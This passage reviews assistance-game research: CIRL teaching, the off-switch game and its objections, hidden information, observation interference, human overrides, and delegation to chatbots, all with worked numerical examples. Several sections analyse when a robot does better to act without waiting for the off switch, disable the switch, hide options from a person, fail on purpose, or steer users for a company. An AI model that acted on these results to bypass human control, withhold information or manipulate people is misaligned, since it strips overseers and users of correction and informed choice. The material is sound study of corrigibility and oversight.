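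Earlier methods for inferring goals assumed that people do a task as well as they can, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is not always the person's best strategy. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

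| Person makes | Value of person's items | Robot then makes | Value of robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1 from the robot's work. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each item when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, and the robot infers from this that the two are worth about the same. A robot that assumes people only perform the task and never teach therefore has the wrong model of them.

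The researchers also simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid while the robot inferred which areas were valuable. The robot later did better if the person had visited several valuable areas instead of going straight to the best one. It did best when it assumed a moderate λ. If the robot assumes that λ is 0, it can't learn anything about the person's goal from their route. If it assumes a very high λ, it expects a perfect route, and many goals can share the same perfect route.

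These solutions require the person and the robot to agree on what each action means, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow such an agreement. The games are also hard to solve, though *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the difficulty by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is rational.

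### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the same research group, examines when a machine has an incentive to let a person turn it off. A robot considering an action can take it immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the action goes ahead, both receive whatever it is worth to the person.

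If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as the other options, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

The result changes when the person can make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. The person knows which, but makes the wrong decision with probability ε. The average payoffs are:

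acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

waiting = 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

Waiting is better than acting if the person's error rate, ε, is less than 1 − p. The robot should wait only if the person is right more often than the robot would be by acting. The table shows the payoffs when the person errs 10% of the time.

| Probability that the action is good | Payoff of acting | Payoff of waiting | Waiting is better if ε is below |
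|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.01 |

The person is equally reliable in every row. The robot stops deferring only because it has become more confident, and if its confidence is justified, the person is better off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

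They also derive a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and C is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decision carries information. The second term is what the robot would lose if the off switch were pressed at random.

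Developers could increase the chance that the robot waits by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more possible actions.

### Errors when more is at stake

The calculation above uses a single error rate, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logit rule, under which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Whether the robot should wait can depend on which of these assumptions is used.

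Suppose a good action is still worth 10 but a bad one now loses 100. The robot is 95% sure that the action is good, so acting yields 4.5 on average. The person wrongly stops good actions 40% of the time. If they also allow bad actions 40% of the time, waiting yields 3.7 and the robot should act. But under the logit rule, someone who errs 40% of the time when 10 is at stake errs less than 2% of the time when 100 is at stake. Waiting then yields 5.6, and the robot should wait.

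The robot cannot learn which model is right by observing the person's low-stakes decisions. The logit rule may suit an adult who pays more attention when a decision matters, but it does not suit the toddler, who will not understand a fault in the car any better because it is dangerous.

### Objections to the off-switch result

The robot may not know how reliable the person is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) uses Harsanyi's method to model a robot that is uncertain about both the action's value and the person's rationality. In the numerical example, if the person's reliability is unrelated to whether the action is good, only the average error rate matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the person errs 1% of the time and a 10% chance that they are confused and choose at random. The average error rate is 5.9%, so a robot that is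 95% sure of its action should not wait, even though the person is probably very reliable.

A robot may also have the wrong model of the person, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for future work. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, it should wait when the person's error rate is below 10%. Suppose the true rate is 5% but the robot assumes 15%. It acts and earns 8 when waiting would have earned 8.5. If the true rate is 15% but the robot assumes 5%, it waits and earns 7.5 when acting would have earned 8. The loss is 0.5 either way, but the second mistake is easier to correct, because a robot that waits sees the person's decisions and can revise its estimate, while a robot that always acts gets no such evidence.

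Overconfidence about the action itself lowers the payoff more. If the robot believes the action has a 99% chance of being good but the true chance is 60%, it acts and earns 2 on average. Letting a person who errs 10% of the time decide would have earned 5 on average.

Asking the person can also take more time than the answer is worth. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result depends on free human feedback, a point that Garber, Subramani and colleagues repeat in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). When the robot is 95% sure, even a person who never makes a mistake adds only 0.5 to the average payoff, so a robot that counts the person's time should not ask if that time is worth more than 0.5. The robot may also have other ways to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it could then disable the switch, gather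 the information and decide for itself.

Another objection is that people may value being able to stop a machine even when stopping it does not improve the outcome. Garber and colleagues note that payoff functions often leave out things people care about, so a strategy that maximises the payoff can still be undesirable. If the person's control is worth v in itself, waiting is better when v is greater than 10(p + ε − 1). For a person who errs 10% of the time, a v of 1 is enough however confident the robot is. But if the stakes were 1,000 instead of 10, v would have to be 100. A robot that weighs control against other benefits will therefore act without waiting when the stakes are high enough. A rule that the robot must always wait avoids this, but it would also let the toddler switch the robot off.

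### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber and colleagues studied what happens when the person and the machine each have private information. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

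| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person cannot tell whether the code is old or new. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running old code without asking and waiting only when the code is new. The best strategy is therefore sometimes to act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

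If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always wait, and the average payoff would be 2. More generally, a machine loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person does.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit. If the person sees the full version number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking and waits only with the other. The person can then infer the type of code from being asked, and combining this with the full version number lets them prevent the only serious crash. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send a limited number of messages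 can reduce deference, although it never reduces the best achievable payoff.

These results assume that the person understands what the assistant's question implies. Garber and colleagues also consider someone who ignores that implication, much like the fully cursed buyer in the used-car example. Giving such a person more information can lower both sides' payoffs, so a helpful assistant may have a reason to withhold it.

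### Hiding information to help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) examine this incentive in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An assistant interferes with observations if it chooses an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

In one example, a person chooses from a list of versions of a software package. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the person's other software. It can't send a message, but it can remove items from the list. Its best strategy is to hide every incompatible version, so that even someone who takes the list at face value picks one that works. A person who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. If the assistant could communicate freely, it would not need to hide anything, though reading its messages would take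 the person time.

Human error can give the assistant a reason to hide information even when the assistant has no private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can provide a full manual, which lists the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which setting is better. The person follows the logit rule with λ = 1.

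| Shown to the person | Value of better setting, as the person sees it | Probability of choosing it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 73% or 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary does better because the modelled person is careless when little is at stake, and the summary hides that the choice sometimes hardly matters. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the longer manual is easier to misread, but their calculation does not include its length. If the person made mistakes at the same rate whatever the stakes, the manual and the summary would give the same average payoff. The case for hiding information here therefore depends entirely on the logit rule, which the researchers did not test on people.

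In another simulation, a person chose among five products whose value depended partly on information that only the assistant had. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself. When the person was more rational, hiding that many destroyed useful information. An assistant that underestimates the person's rationality (λ) would therefore take over decisions that the person could have made better.

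### When the person can override the machine

In the off-switch game, the person can act only if the robot waits. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022), the person has the final say at every step. The machine proposes an action, and the person either accepts it or incurs a penalty for replacing it with their own. The simulated person overrides the machine if they expect to gain more than the penalty, optimistically assuming that the machine will do what they want from then on.

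In the main example, a person's preferences change over time. The person asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person discounts a reward that is t steps away by dividing it by 1 + γt, a rule called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose γ is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and the vegan meal, three steps further on, is worth 10. Six steps before the shop, the doughnut has a discounted value of 0.86 and the meal 1.0, so the person prefers the meal. At the shop, the discounted values are 6 for the doughnut and 2.5 for the meal, so the person stops for a doughnut. The machine discounts by a constant 5% per step, so it prefers the meal throughout.

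Çelikok and colleagues simulated people with a γ of 7.5. What the machine could do depended on the cost of overriding it:

| Cost of an override | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Person overrides the machine and stops for a doughnut |
| About 0.2 to 0.4 | Person accepts a detour, two steps longer, that avoids the shop |
| 0.4 or more | Machine takes the shortest route without stopping |

At the start, the machine did not know γ or the cost. It tried the shortest route, learned from being overridden and then proposed the detour. In another simulated task, where the person had the correct model of the world and the machine did not, the machine learned from the overrides to behave better.

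The two sides may also disagree about facts that neither can observe directly. In another example, a rover must collect good rocks, and the machine knows its sensor works well from a distance. The person believes the sensor is unreliable and will not let the rover act on its readings. The machine could persuade them by repeating the measurements, but this might take longer than driving to every rock. The machine's better knowledge is then of little practical use, because the person has no quick way to confirm it.

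### Checking or delegating

A person using a chatbot or coding assistant usually decides how much of its work to check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five strategies. A user can treat each answer as material for their own reasoning, develop a result with the machine over several rounds, check every answer before using it, check only when the stakes are high, or accept answers by default.

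In Hila's model, users switch strategies according to how much they trust the machine, how many errors they notice, how much effort checking takes, and their past experience and priorities. Users who want to understand a subject may delegate more as their trust grows, then pull back when they find mistakes. Users who mainly want to produce more may settle into accepting everything. Because they rarely check, they notice few errors, so they see little reason to start.

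This can happen even if users are rational. Suppose an error costs the user $100, and a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. Checking is worthwhile if the machine errs more than 2.5% of the time. At an error rate of 3%, the user checks, and 0.6% of the results contain an undetected error. If the machine's error rate falls to 2%, the user stops checking, and undetected errors rise to 2%. The user is better off, since the average cost per task falls from $2.60 to $2, but more than three times as many errors now reach anyone who relies on the results.

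Hila describes the wider problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone benefits if all users check their work, but each gains by delegating while others check. Once most people delegate, careful users may have to do the same to keep up. Hila calls this delegation lock-in and represents the benefit of delegating as:

benefit = quality of results / effort + r × number of people delegating

The constant r measures the advantage of working as others do. Quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. The other terms can still keep delegation attractive, though disclosure rules and audits could change these incentives. Hila does not estimate the model's parameters or test it on users, so the model cannot show how likely lock-in is.

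### Helping people and steering them

A machine with a good model of a person can help them in ways that a simpler machine cannot. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot that clears a table with a person who does not know the robot's limits. If the robot cannot lift a full bottle at the far end of the table, it may try and fail on purpose so that the person learns to empty the bottle first. The model assumes that the person has a fixed probability of learning from each attempt, and the robot weighs the drawback of failing now against the benefit of better teamwork later.

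Suppose a familiar method earns 5 per round, and a new one earns nothing until the person understands it and 10 per round after that. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of teaching the person, and the robot can see whether the person has learned, failing on purpose gives a higher expected total when at least four rounds remain. In an experiment with people, teams performed significantly better when the robot used this model than when it assumed that people would fully adopt its plan.

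The same kind of model can be used against the person. In simulations, planners with access to learners' rules have exploited those learners, and in the reward-timing experiment a machine steered real people's choices. Hila argues that AI companies profit from engagement and may therefore train systems to sound confident and agreeable instead of making their answers easier to check. A company that knew how much each user was willing to check could also predict which errors that user would miss.

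Whether a better model helps or harms the person depends first on whose payoff the machine maximises. The assistance game assumes that the machine and the person share a payoff, and every result about helpful deference or helpful concealment relies on this assumption. If the machine serves a company whose interests differ from the user's, it can use the same calculations to get the user to accept what the company wants. For instance, the car could use a detour to keep the user away from a competitor's shop as effectively as from a temptation.

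Even with a shared payoff, the machine must be able to distinguish the person's mistakes from their preferences. Under the logit rule, someone who chooses one restaurant over another 73% of the time may have a λ of 1 and a preference worth 1, or a λ of 0.1 and a preference worth 10. Preventing the other 27% of choices would gain the person little in the first case and a lot in the second. The choices fit both cases equally well, so the machine needs other evidence, such as what the person says or whether they later regret the choice. Çelikok and colleagues count the doughnut as a mistake because they judge each route by its total undiscounted reward, but someone who simply wanted a doughnut would not consider it a mistake.

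A machine also has less power to steer someone who can easily override it, whatever the machine's goal. But in the restaurant example, a person who could override the car very easily would stop for the doughnut every time, and the car could not help them keep to their original plan.
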